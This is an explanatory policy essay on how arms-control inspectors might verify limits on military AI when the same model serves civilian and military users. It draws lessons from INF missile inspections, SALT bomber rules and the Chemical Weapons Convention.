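# Verifying limits on military AI when the same model serves civilian and military users

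## Why a shared model is hard to inspect

Verification is how one party to an agreement judges whether another is keeping it. In arms control, this has mostly meant observing physical objects, such as missiles in silos, warships in a yard or tanks past an agreed line. An agreement to limit military artificial intelligence would have to do without most such observation, because armed forces now run many of the same AI systems as companies and hospitals do. These systems are general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which users adapt to each one with instructions, tools or a little further training.

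A hospital and a military headquarters could each run the same model on their own computers. Each would hold a file of weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of the file can run it. The weights are set by training, which *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) divides into two stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on a simple task, such as predicting the next word, using a vast body of text, and the weights come to capture general patterns. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller set of chosen examples, to make the model more useful or better in one field. Training is followed by inference, which is running the model to get answers, and deployment, which is putting it into service with software, data and people around it.

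A hospital can use a model to summarize a patient's history for a surgeon, and a military headquarters can use another copy of it to summarize a week of drone reports for a targeting officer. Neither use changes the model's weights, so an inspector who compared the two files would find them identical and learn nothing about how either site uses the model. The differences are all outside the file, in the text people send in, the databases and tools engineers have connected, and what people do with the answers.

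A shared model is one whose weights are used in both civilian and military systems. Fine-tuning the military copy helps an inspector less than one might hope. If a military headquarters fine-tuned its copy on satellite pictures, the inspector could see that some weights had changed, but to learn why, she would have to query the model or see the training examples. Adapting a civilian model for military use can also take little change. In Hickey's example, an army could adapt a medical diagnosis model for battlefield triage.

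### What a limit can cover

Arms control can apply at different stages of a weapon's life. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, lists agreements on research, development, production, fielding and employment. It notes that some treaties bar access to a technology, while others cap the number of weapons or ban a way of fighting. For a shared model, it helps to distinguish limits on training, possession, place of deployment and use.

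A limit on training would apply to the model's developer. Large training runs are fairly easy to detect because they use thousands of specialised chips for weeks. But a model in training is not yet military or civilian, so the limit would affect both kinds of user. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that newer models can gain abilities by using more computation at inference, without a new training run to detect.

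A limit on possession would specify who may hold the model's weights. Hickey notes that the file is small enough to move without easy detection. Finding a copy inside a defence ministry would also prove little about how the ministry uses it, because defence ministries run payrolls and hospitals too.

A limit on where a model can be deployed would keep it off particular machines or networks, such as those that control nuclear forces. To verify the limit, an inspector needs a list of those machines, some assurance that the list is complete, and a way to tell what each machine runs.

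A limit on use would let a military headquarters keep its model but forbid using it for certain tasks, such as choosing targets without a person's approval. The evidence of compliance would be in requests, answers and orders, which are among the records an army would be least willing to show a rival.

Rules on training and possession are capability limits, which govern what a party may build or have. Use limits govern what the party may do with what it has. A rule about location combines the two, because it bans having the model in a particular place to prevent how it might be used there. Generally, the closer a limit is to the conduct that worries people, the more secret the evidence of compliance is.

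### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every technology has both military and civilian applications, so the label "dual use" explains little about why some are hard to inspect. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), which gives the fullest account of the problem, replaces the label with two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and it has four attributes. The first is physical difference. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a freighter lacks, whereas a lethal microbe looks much like a useful one. The second is the development pathway, meaning whether the military and civilian versions are made with the same equipment and methods. The third is doctrine and deployment, because states may station and operate the military version in a recognisable pattern. The fourth is the speed of conversion, because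 others have more time to notice if turning the civilian version into a weapon takes months.

A shared model is hard to inspect because the civilian and military copies are identical files from the same training run. Converting a civilian copy to military use can take no longer than typing a new instruction. Only their deployment leaves much room for a visible difference.

Integration is how widely a technology is used in armed forces and the economy. Its two attributes are pervasiveness, which is the range and depth of the tasks the technology performs, and marginal cost, because cheaper technologies spread more easily. Drones score high on integration. Nuclear technology is very important but scores low, because it does a few expensive jobs in places kept separate from everything else.

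The two variables matter because they affect how much an inspection must disclose to detect a violation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), summarising earlier work by Andrew Coe and Vaynman, describes the ideal inspection as one that would reveal only whether a state was complying, but real inspections reveal more. Inspectors must see a great deal to detect a violation when military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and whatever they see discloses a great deal about other matters when the technology is highly integrated. An inspector who checks that a civilian drone factory makes no armed drones also learns how many military drones the country could build in a war, and perhaps how a commercial rival designs its power systems. Daley makes a similar point about a large AI computing cluster, which may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. Someone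 monitoring it could learn how fast the state can mobilise computing and where its bottlenecks are.

Combining the two variables gives four predictions. Vaynman and Volpe checked them against 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution.

| | Niche technology | Highly integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement. 2 episodes: long-range rockets from 1970, space technology before 1970 | Inspections disclose too much, but states hardly need them. 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery |
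| **Hard to tell apart** | States need intrusive inspections and can bear them. 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology | The "dead zone": states need intrusive inspections and cannot bear them. 5 episodes |

The episodes add up to 29 because five technologies changed their character over time and appear twice.

### Satellites, rockets and the dead zone

The five episodes in the dead zone are motor vehicles since 1885, biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons since 1969, space technology since 1970 and drones since 2006. Efforts to negotiate limits produced one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing verification system. Daley cautions that ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality and export controls, helped defeat the attempt to create one.

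Vaynman and Volpe trace the case of space most closely. In the 1960s American intelligence had little trouble telling a scientific satellite from a weapon in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons there without providing for inspection. During the 1970s spacecraft learned to manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Satellites meanwhile became part of commerce and ordinary military operations.

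The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to negotiate limits on anti-satellite weapons, in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned systems. The Americans replied that the Shuttle was a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration said that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that the disclosures from inspection could create "an unacceptable risk".

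Military and civilian rockets, by contrast, became easier to tell apart. In 1964, when the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, Soviet missiles and space launches used the same boosters and launch facilities. The Americans therefore asked for extensive inspections of both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos at remote sites, while space launchers had grown larger, still burned liquid fuel and flew from well-known pads. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily distinguish the two. In the strategic arms talks of that decade, the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

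Better spy satellites are the obvious rival explanation. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the 1971 estimate focuses on physical differences between the rockets and on their diverging development, and that the Americans had already located the main Soviet launch sites by 1962. That is a fair answer, but satellites improved over the same years that the rockets became easier to tell apart, so one case cannot fully separate the two explanations. The comparison between the two sets of talks is more persuasive. In June 1979 the same two governments signed a treaty on missiles while making little progress on anti-satellite weapons. General hostility explains that difference poorly, since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which ended the thaw between them, came only that December.

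### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They predict that military systems will look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in code, and that AI will be used so widely in the armed forces and the economy that states will refuse to open it to inspection. They expect this to hold even when uncertainty about the technology fades and even between equally strong rivals.

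One proposal is to manage behaviour instead of capability by watching the effects of what states do. This avoids much of the detection and disclosure problem, but other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Lamberth and Scharre work out where the approach could apply. States could agree, for example, on how uncrewed ships must behave near other vessels, regardless of the algorithm on board. But a rival would probably never see what part AI plays in nuclear command, and a software update can change even visible behaviour overnight. Updates also undermine inspection of the software itself, since a state can install a new version once the inspectors have left.

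One difficulty with the forecast is that its data set leaves out components, support functions, means of production, and technologies that enable or enhance weapons. A general-purpose model usually falls into one of these categories. Vaynman and Volpe defend these exclusions by saying that the excluded technologies would have made their theory look better. For instance, they would rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and they say that no international agreement limits them. Including them would have added easy successes for the theory, since states had little to gain from mutual restraint on these technologies anyway.

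The defence is honest, but the forecast for AI still depends on extending the theory to a class of technology on which nobody has tested it. The defence also covers only briefly the export controls that Western governments did place on supercomputers.

The nearest thing to a test of the theory is a case in the paper's appendix. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to stop arms production in Germany, which had some 7,000 factories, many of them able to make both military and commercial goods. The inspectors were told to separate machinery for general use from machinery intended specially for war material, but they often could not, and the firm Rheinmetall managed to build artillery under cover of railway work. The case supports the detection half of the theory but doesn't test the disclosure half, because a defeated Germany could not refuse the inspectors entry.

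The sample is also small. Five episodes produced no verified agreement, but if the true chance of success in such cases were 45 per cent, five failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. This calculation assumes the episodes are independent, which they are not. The people who rated the technologies also knew how the negotiations had ended. They publish their coding rules, which helps, and they do not claim that technology alone determines the outcome.

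The last difficulty is that distinguishability changes over time. Of the five technologies that appear twice in the data, rockets and firearms became easier to tell apart, space technology and drones became harder, and biotechnology changed only in how widely people used it. Vaynman and Volpe discuss this in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They still put AI in the dead zone, but they stress that when governments moved missiles into silos to help them survive an attack, they unintentionally made the missiles recognisable to foreign inspectors. States could deliberately make military AI recognisable by requiring distinct hardware, isolated networks or technical markers for the AI in weapon systems. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to set such standards.

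*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes armed forces increasingly relying on public cloud computing and on the same models civilians use. It calls for a commitment to keep civilian and military models, staff and infrastructure separate.

### Where in a model's life the difference appears

Vaynman and Volpe give each technology one rating for a whole period. Hickey, who was working at OpenAI when he wrote, argues that AI's rating varies along the path from raw materials to service, which he divides into four stages: inputs, capabilities, use cases and deployment.

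Military and civilian AI differ very little in their inputs, which are data, algorithms and computing power. Hickey rates algorithms very low for distinguishability, data low, and computing low to medium. Computing rates slightly higher because chips and the machines that make them are physical and few companies supply them. Fine-tuning data reveals more about a developer's purpose than the huge, general dataset used for pre-training.

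Inspecting a model's capabilities to verify limits on military use gets harder as models improve. A narrow system for steering cars can do only limited harm elsewhere, but skill at long-term planning is as useful to a military general staff as to a company. Inspection is also harder because even the developer discovers some of what a model can do only by testing it.

Use cases, where the model sits inside a larger system, are more promising. Hickey rates that system's hardware high and its software medium. He cites the American Aegis missile defence, whose limited range let the United States show in 2009 that the system was meant to counter Iran, not Russia. A model that advises an officer through a screen gives no comparable sign of its purpose.

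How hard a deployed model is to inspect depends on how much its civilian and military versions differ. A drone needs fast answers from a small onboard computer, so its model may well differ from an office assistant. A military model for planning or research need not differ from a civilian one. Hickey suggests thinking in terms of a conversion rate. If an *x* per cent improvement in civilian capability brings a *y* per cent improvement in military capability, a ratio *y/x* close to 1 means the two are nearly impossible to tell apart. He offers this as a way to frame the question and gives no measurements. The ratings are also one analyst's judgement.

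In 2024 he thought the ratio was low, because armies hardly used such models. That estimate is now out of date. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a custom ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). By July the platform had recorded almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the platform, which is open to three million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). These figures are evidence of integration, but they don't measure how much of the work relates to fighting.

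There are also signs that military customers may want a different version of the model from the public one. For *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) obtained a contract document through a lawsuit. It included a clause requesting a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected the clause and that the final agreement omits it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A model that seldom refuses military requests would behave differently from the public one, and an inspector allowed to question it could notice the difference.

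### Are civilian and military AI inseparable?

Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that civilian and military AI are the same technology deployed in different contexts. He therefore calls them "completely inseparable" and a restriction on the military side alone "structurally impossible". He concludes that stopping military AI would require stopping economic AI, and that no country would accept this.

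This claim is close to right for the weights, as the hospital and the headquarters show, but it goes too far as a claim about every possible limit. Dasdan asserts it without testing it, in what he labels a preliminary working paper, and he concedes that deployment contexts differ. A rule about where or how a model is used applies to that difference. States have also limited uses of a technology before without limiting the technology itself. Lamberth and Scharre cite the ban on blinding lasers, which forbids weapons designed to blind people permanently but sets no limit on a laser's power. The ban has held so far, but they also find that arms control works best for weapons that armies do not value much, and few armies would put AI in that class.

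Other work assumes that military and civilian computing can be told apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes limits on computing for military AI systems only, to spare civilian innovation. That would work for systems that a state declares as military or that others can recognise, but not for a civilian data centre that secretly takes on military work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips with built-in means of proving or restricting what they do, treats the need to check civilian computing as a question of fact. Checks are needed only if some dangerous uses would escape intelligence services searching for the relevant military facilities.

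### How much a piece of evidence proves

Distinguishability can be put as a number. For any observation, divide the probability of seeing it if the use is military by the probability of seeing it if the use is civilian. The result is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says how to apply it:

odds of military use after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

As an illustration, an inspector might start out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a data centre is doing forbidden military work, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. She finds the weights of a popular model on the machines. Civilian and military sites are equally likely to have these weights, so her estimate stays at 20 per cent, however carefully she examines the file. If she then found something nine times as likely at a military site as at a civilian one, perhaps a direct link to an army's command network, she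 would multiply the odds by nine to get 2.25, a probability of about 69 per cent.

Suppose 20 of 100 data centres do military work, and the telltale sign appears at 90 per cent of the military sites and 10 per cent of the civilian ones. The inspector will find it at 18 military and 8 civilian sites, so 69 per cent of the sites she flags are military. She will miss two violators, and if she demands a closer look at all 26 flagged sites, eight innocent operators must open their systems to a foreign government. Integration matters here because the more those eight have to hide for unrelated reasons, the less likely their government is to agree to the scheme at all.

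To be 95 per cent sure, she would need a ratio of 76. Two independent signs with a ratio of 9 each would be just enough, because their ratios multiply to 81. But signs are often not independent. An isolated network and strict vetting of staff tend to occur together, in banks as well as in armies, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence.

The ratio also depends on how the host responds. If military systems carry a marker, as Vaynman and Volpe suggest, finding it is strong evidence of military use, but its absence is only weak evidence of civilian use, because a host that meant to cheat would run the unmarked civilian model. The marker helps against cheating only if leaving it off puts the host at a disadvantage, for instance because weapons will not run a model without it.

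The arithmetic also doesn't determine how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Instruments of the time could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Daley points out that neither figure came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

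## Missiles and bombers that looked alike

In the late 1980s, American inspectors had to verify a ban on one Soviet missile while a very similar one stayed legal. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the SS-20, which could carry three nuclear warheads about 5,000 kilometres, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one warhead and a range of 10,500 kilometres. Both missiles travelled on trucks in sealed canisters, the same factory assembled both, and the Soviet Union intended to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. American negotiators feared that the Soviet Union could hide an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister.

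### What the SS-20 and SS-25 had in common

Accounts differ on how closely the two missiles resembled each other. Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz call them "externally identical" in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* says only that they share an identical first stage. The Moscow Times (2012) describes the SS-25 as slightly larger.

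The most detailed account is in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from a history of the treaty's first three years. The SS-20 and SS-25 had physically similar first stages. Their canisters were similar in size and weight, and so were the railcars that took them away from the factory. Someone looking at two closed canisters could easily confuse them, but the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 metres long, respectively.

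The treaty's wording also rules out an identical first stage. Article VI of the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* allowed a country to build a new missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile, if no other stage was similar. So the Soviet Union could keep making the SS-25 only if its second stage remained different. Soviet engineers had presumably created the 20-centimetre gap for their own reasons, but the treaty made it a legal requirement.

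### Counting warheads from outside the canister

At a missile base, inspectors could not see the second stage, so they checked the number of warheads instead. Warheads give off fast neutrons, some of which escape through the canister wall, and three warheads produce a different neutron pattern from one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains how the inspectors used this difference.

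The inspections first needed a benchmark, so in the summer of 1989 an American team visited one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s and measured the neutrons coming from canisters whose contents both sides knew. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings on the spot. That December the two governments signed a memorandum setting the procedure for later visits.

On those visits, a team of up to ten inspectors arrived at short notice and had 24 hours. They set up their detector outside each canister while Soviet escorts watched, and both sides recorded the data. If a reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the missile counted as legal; otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and have it opened.

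A tolerance of 50 per cent was workable because the neutron readings expected from the two missiles were far apart. If three warheads gave off three times as many neutrons as one, a hidden SS-20 would exceed the SS-25 benchmark by 200 per cent. The true ratio depended on the design of the warheads, which is one reason for measuring real missiles first.

The reading did not measure range, although range was what the treaty limited. The method worked because the missile was likely to be one of only two types, which carried different numbers of warheads. An SS-20 carrying a single warhead might have passed, but cheating this way would have meant giving up two-thirds of the missile's warheads and still risking the random opening. Shielding was another possible way to cheat. In a later report, McNeilly and Rothstein describe plans to use detectors under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear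 forces, to check that certain containers held no radiation-absorbing material.

The method also revealed little, because inspectors took a neutron reading without seeing a warhead. Dupree points out in *Radiation detection in treaty verification* that this was the only part of INF verification that dealt with the nuclear components.

### The factory gate at Votkinsk

Preventing new SS-20s from leaving the factory required a different method. The plant was in Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people near the Urals. The first 24 American inspectors arrived on 2 July 1988. They had the right to watch the gates day and night for up to 13 years and could patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plant.

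The treaty's inspection protocol compensated for this by controlling the exits. Any vehicle able to carry an SS-20 or its longest stage had to leave through a single gate, with one road and one railway line. Sensors watched the other exits, of which there could be no more than two. At the gate, the procedure went as follows:

1. The Soviets declared any shipment large and heavy enough to be an SS-20 before it arrived, and stated whether it contained a missile.
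2. The inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle. They had to let it go if it was too small or too light.
3. If a large vehicle supposedly held no missile, they could look inside. The Soviets had to show that any big container in it was innocent.
4. If the vehicle did hold a missile, the inspectors could weigh and measure the canister and take an image of its contents. Eight times a year they could have the end of a canister opened and measure the missile's stages without removing it.

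The imaging system was an X-ray machine called CargoScan. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it measured the length and diameter of the second stage, where the 20-centimetre difference was.

CargoScan did not begin working until March 1990, more than a year and a half after the inspectors arrived. Until then they relied on outside measurements and the eight openings a year. If one in ten missiles leaving the plant had been an SS-20, eight random openings a year would have had a 57 per cent chance of finding at least one in the first year and an 81 per cent chance over two years. Those odds are a fair deterrent to large-scale cheating but a weak one to cheating with a few missiles.

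Installing the scanner also caused the worst dispute at the plant in the treaty's early years. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials objected to the storage of its magnetic tapes, its operating procedures and its X-ray safety. On 1 March 1990, they refused to let a missile railcar leaving the plant go through the scanner. Americans watched the railcar until 9 March, when the Soviets announced that it would leave. The Soviets opened its canister for a visual check, but two more missile railcars left the same day without imaging. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both sides then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that kept the scanner within the terms of the treaty. It was in use by the end of the month.

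The arrangement was reciprocal. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet inspectors watched a former missile-motor plant at Magna, Utah, where they checked any cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres.

### Observable differences on bombers

Negotiators faced a similar problem eight years before the INF Treaty, when they had no right to visit the other side's bases. SALT II, the strategic arms treaty of June 1979, limited heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union also used bomber airframes as tankers and patrol aircraft. The treaty therefore introduced "functionally related observable differences", which are features visible to the other side that show whether an aircraft can do the job the treaty restricts. For example, a tanker without a bomb bay cannot drop bombs, and satellite photographs can show that the bomb bay doors are missing. The treaty required the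 Soviet Union to give such differences to 31 tankers that NATO called Bisons. SALT II never entered into force, though both governments broadly observed its limits for several years.

Some visible differences were not functional. SALT II also required bombers with long-range cruise missiles to be recognisable, so the US Air Force gave its cruise-missile B-52Gs a curved fairing where the wing met the body. Satellites could see the fairing, but a B-52G could launch the missiles without it.

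Later conversions changed what the aircraft could do. Between 2007 and 2011, the Air Force finished converting the B-1B to a purely conventional role. Workers welded metal sleeves into the attachment points for cruise-missile pylons and removed cable connectors needed to arm nuclear weapons. These changes were small and invisible to satellites, so the other side had to send inspectors.

Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces from 2011 to February 2026, the Air Force also converted 41 B-52Hs. In 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm that these aircraft could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The treaty's inspection annex, which NTI hosts, required each country to put a permanent unique identifier on every heavy bomber. The identifiers helped inspectors keep track of individual aircraft, but they didn't show whether an aircraft could carry nuclear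 weapons.

### A test for useful differences

These rules imply that a difference is useful for verification when the other side can see it, it is tied to the restricted function, and it is hard to undo. The INF Treaty required the weapons it eliminated to be destroyed in ways that were hard to undo. To scrap an SS-20 launcher, workers had to cut at least 78 centimetres off the chassis behind the rear axle. They also had to cut the launching mechanism in half at places that were not assembly joints, so that nobody could bolt it back together.

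| Difference | Who could see it | Link to the restricted function | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead on the SS-25, three on the SS-20 | Inspectors with a detector beside the canister | Indirect, since the ban concerned range | High: an SS-20 with one warhead loses two-thirds of its warheads |
| Longer second stage on the SS-25 | Inspectors with an X-ray machine or an open canister | Closer, since the stages help determine range | High: a disguised SS-20 would need a redesign |
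| Wing fairing on cruise-missile B-52Gs | Satellites | None | Low |
| Metal sleeves and missing connectors on B-1Bs | Inspectors close to the aircraft | Direct | Moderate |

None of these differences is perfect on all three counts. The missile inspections worked because they combined several imperfect ones, so a trick that defeated the neutron detector would not also defeat the random openings or the scanner at Votkinsk.

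### Proposals for separate military models

A shared model has no natural equivalent of the SS-25's second stage, but governments could create one by keeping military and civilian models separate. Several proposals would separate them, mostly for reasons other than arms control.

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that military security may require insulating military AI from commercial models. Commercial developers train their models on huge collections of web data and rely on many outside workers to rate the answers. An adversary could plant harmful examples in the data or give misleading ratings, and an army that later bought the model would struggle to trace the damage. The models may also have absorbed personal information that could help someone choose targets. Khlaaf and her co-authors therefore want governments to assess whether they can build military-only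 models without commercial sources. They acknowledge that such a model would still make mistakes, and that an adversary who could observe its answers might still extract some of its training data.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* proposes separate military and civilian models, staff and infrastructure, but leaves the details to each institution. Universities and companies would publish their own rules and disclose their military funding. The main purpose is to protect civilian research, but the paper also gives operators a legal reason to want separation. Under the laws of war, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action, and it is unclear how this applies to a data centre or model that serves both civilian and military users. The declarations would be voluntary, which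 is a weakness for verification, and the paper reports that many institutions have quietly moved away from such policies.

The cheapest form of separation is a government version of a commercial model. The developer keeps most of the original training and changes the model's behaviour for one customer. Anthropic announced one such family, Claude Gov, in June 2025, and the model with few refusals that the Pentagon requested from OpenAI would have been another example.

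### Would a separate model pass?

Suppose two countries agreed that their armed forces would use only declared military models, each trained separately from any civilian one. An inspector with access to the files could easily tell the declared models from others. She would compute each file's short digital fingerprint, which changes if even one weight changes, and compare it with the fingerprints of the declared models. She could not do this by satellite, and she would also need signed proof that the file she examined was the one running.

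The link to function is much weaker for AI models. A tanker without a bomb bay cannot bomb, but a civilian model without military training can still summarise drone reports or draft a plan of attack. Training a separate military model does not remove these abilities from the civilian one. At Votkinsk, the inspectors were looking for a banned object hidden in a permitted container. With AI, the likely violation is using a permitted model for a forbidden job, and the model would look exactly as it should.

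The army could undo the separation with almost no effort by copying the civilian weights onto its own machines. Unique identifiers worked for bombers partly because nobody can copy a bomber quickly. Hickey notes that even an inspector with access to a weapon would find it hard to confirm which model it uses.

This makes a fully separate model poor value for verification. To build one, a government must repeat the expensive pre-training, find suitable data and pay for separate computers and staff, and none of this spending makes cheating harder. Its army also loses the improvements that civilian customers finance, unless it pays for them again. A government version made by fine-tuning avoids most of these costs, but it doesn't make cheating harder either, because it remains close to the civilian model and engineers can change it again just as cheaply.

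Separation would work better if the civilian model were clearly worse at the military job. Khlaaf and colleagues say that narrow models built for one military purpose are more effective at their task. If so, an army that secretly went back to a civilian model would get worse results. Their claim is plausible for drones, but much less so for planning or intelligence analysis.

The equipment around the model is a more promising place for an observable difference. Hickey thinks limits on weapon platforms are more workable than limits on models, and suggests restricting how armed forces combine the two. For example, a treaty could require a missile launcher to have no data connection through which a model could send it commands. Like the missing connectors on the B-1B, this difference would be visible to an inspector, tied to the function being limited, and reversible only with physical work.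 Such a rule would not cover a model that only advises an officer.

A difference that exists only in software is unlikely to reassure a rival. The American missile-defence site in Romania uses a type of launcher whose naval version can also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, and Russia complained that this violated the INF Treaty. According to Russia Matters, the United States answered that the land-based launchers could not fire Tomahawks, partly because they would need software changes, and Russia was not convinced. Russia had political reasons to press the complaint, but its doubt about the software was reasonable because it could not see the code and could not know how long a change would take.

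### Does AI lack a physical measurement?

Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, draw a pessimistic lesson from the neutron detector. Nuclear verification, they write, relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards, but there is no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes from AI systems before they happen. Researchers are trying to reverse-engineer how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

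This comparison holds AI to a higher standard than the treaty set for missiles. The neutron detector did not predict harmful outcomes either. It showed only which of two known types of missile was in the canister, not whether a Soviet commander would launch an SS-25, or at what target. A digital fingerprint is a better tool for identifying an AI model, because it either matches or doesn't, with no need for a 50 per cent tolerance, and it discloses almost nothing else about the file.

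Once inspectors identified a missile as an SS-20, they knew it was illegal, but identifying a model that civilian and military users share doesn't show whether anyone has violated an agreement that restricts only its use. The claim that AI has no physical measurement is therefore too broad, but it is right about the measurement needed to verify a limit on use.

Fujimoto and Benz themselves qualify the claim. Later in the same paper, they describe computing power as something inspectors can quantify and verify, and propose monitoring it in military AI. They suspect that the amount of computing tracks danger more closely in military systems than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis for others to test. Khlaaf and colleagues would doubt it, since they argue that computing thresholds are a poor guide to what a model can do because developers have matched the abilities of large models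 with far less computing. Even a perfect measurement of computing would not show who the work was for.

Physical measurement also depended on more cooperation than the comparison suggests. The Americans could interpret their neutron readings only because the Soviets had shown them a real SS-20 and a real SS-25. START went further by requiring the inspecting country to offer samples of almost all its detection equipment for the other side to buy or examine before first use, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*. For a fingerprint check on AI models, each army would likewise have to let a rival take the fingerprint of a declared military model, and both would have to trust the device that read it.

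## The Chemical Weapons Convention and dual-use chemicals

The missile inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for an object that was illegal wherever they found it. Chemical inspectors seldom have that advantage, because many substances that can kill people also have ordinary uses. Factories make plastics from phosgene, which was used as a choking gas in the First World War, and some inks contain thiodiglycol, which is also used to make mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore bans toxic chemicals when they are intended for weapons and allows most of them to be traded for other uses.

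The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has 193 member states. By July 2023, according to the OPCW's report on 2024 (OPCW, 2025), they had verified the destruction of about 70,500 tonnes of chemical agents, all of the main stockpiles that members had declared. Checking that thousands of working factories are not making more is harder than verifying the destruction of declared weapons, and it is closer to the problem of verifying limits on an AI model that serves both civilian and military users.

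### A ban on a purpose

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts every toxic chemical, and every precursor from which one could be made, as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes. This rule is known as the general purpose criterion.

"Toxic" covers anything that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. The permitted purposes fall into four groups:

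- peaceful work in industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals, such as testing gas masks
- military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone
- law enforcement, including riot control at home

The criterion requires that a chemical be intended for a permitted purpose and that its type and quantity suit that purpose. A water company with 50 tonnes of chlorine meets both requirements. An army with 50 tonnes of sarin might say it only wants to test gas masks, but mask-testing needs very little sarin, so the army fails the second requirement regardless of its intentions. Quantity therefore gives an inspector some evidence of purpose.

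The criterion also covers chemicals that the negotiators never thought of. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog and not included in the treaty's lists. In response, the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) states that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

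Tear gas is the closest chemical parallel to a shared model. Police may use it against rioters, but the treaty forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. The chemical is the same in both cases, so only its surroundings point to a forbidden use. A canister in a police store is no evidence of a violation, and 137 members have declared that they hold tear gas or similar agents. Finding it on a battlefield is much stronger evidence, and the OPCW has several times confirmed the tear gas CS in battlefield samples at Ukraine's request.

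But a purpose test still has to be enforced. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site quotes similar wording about types and quantities from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but that treaty has no inspectors to apply it.

### Lists and thresholds

Inspectors could not examine every toxic chemical, so the treaty lists the ones that need routine checking in three schedules. The schedules rank chemicals roughly by their commercial use and their relevance to chemical warfare, according to UK government guidance for companies awaiting an inspection (2016). Schedule 1 lists agents with little or no civilian use. A country may make no more than one tonne of them in total each year, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*. Schedule 3 lists 17 chemicals that industry makes in bulk, and the UK government tells companies to declare any site that produces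 more than 30 tonnes of one of them (*Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2025).

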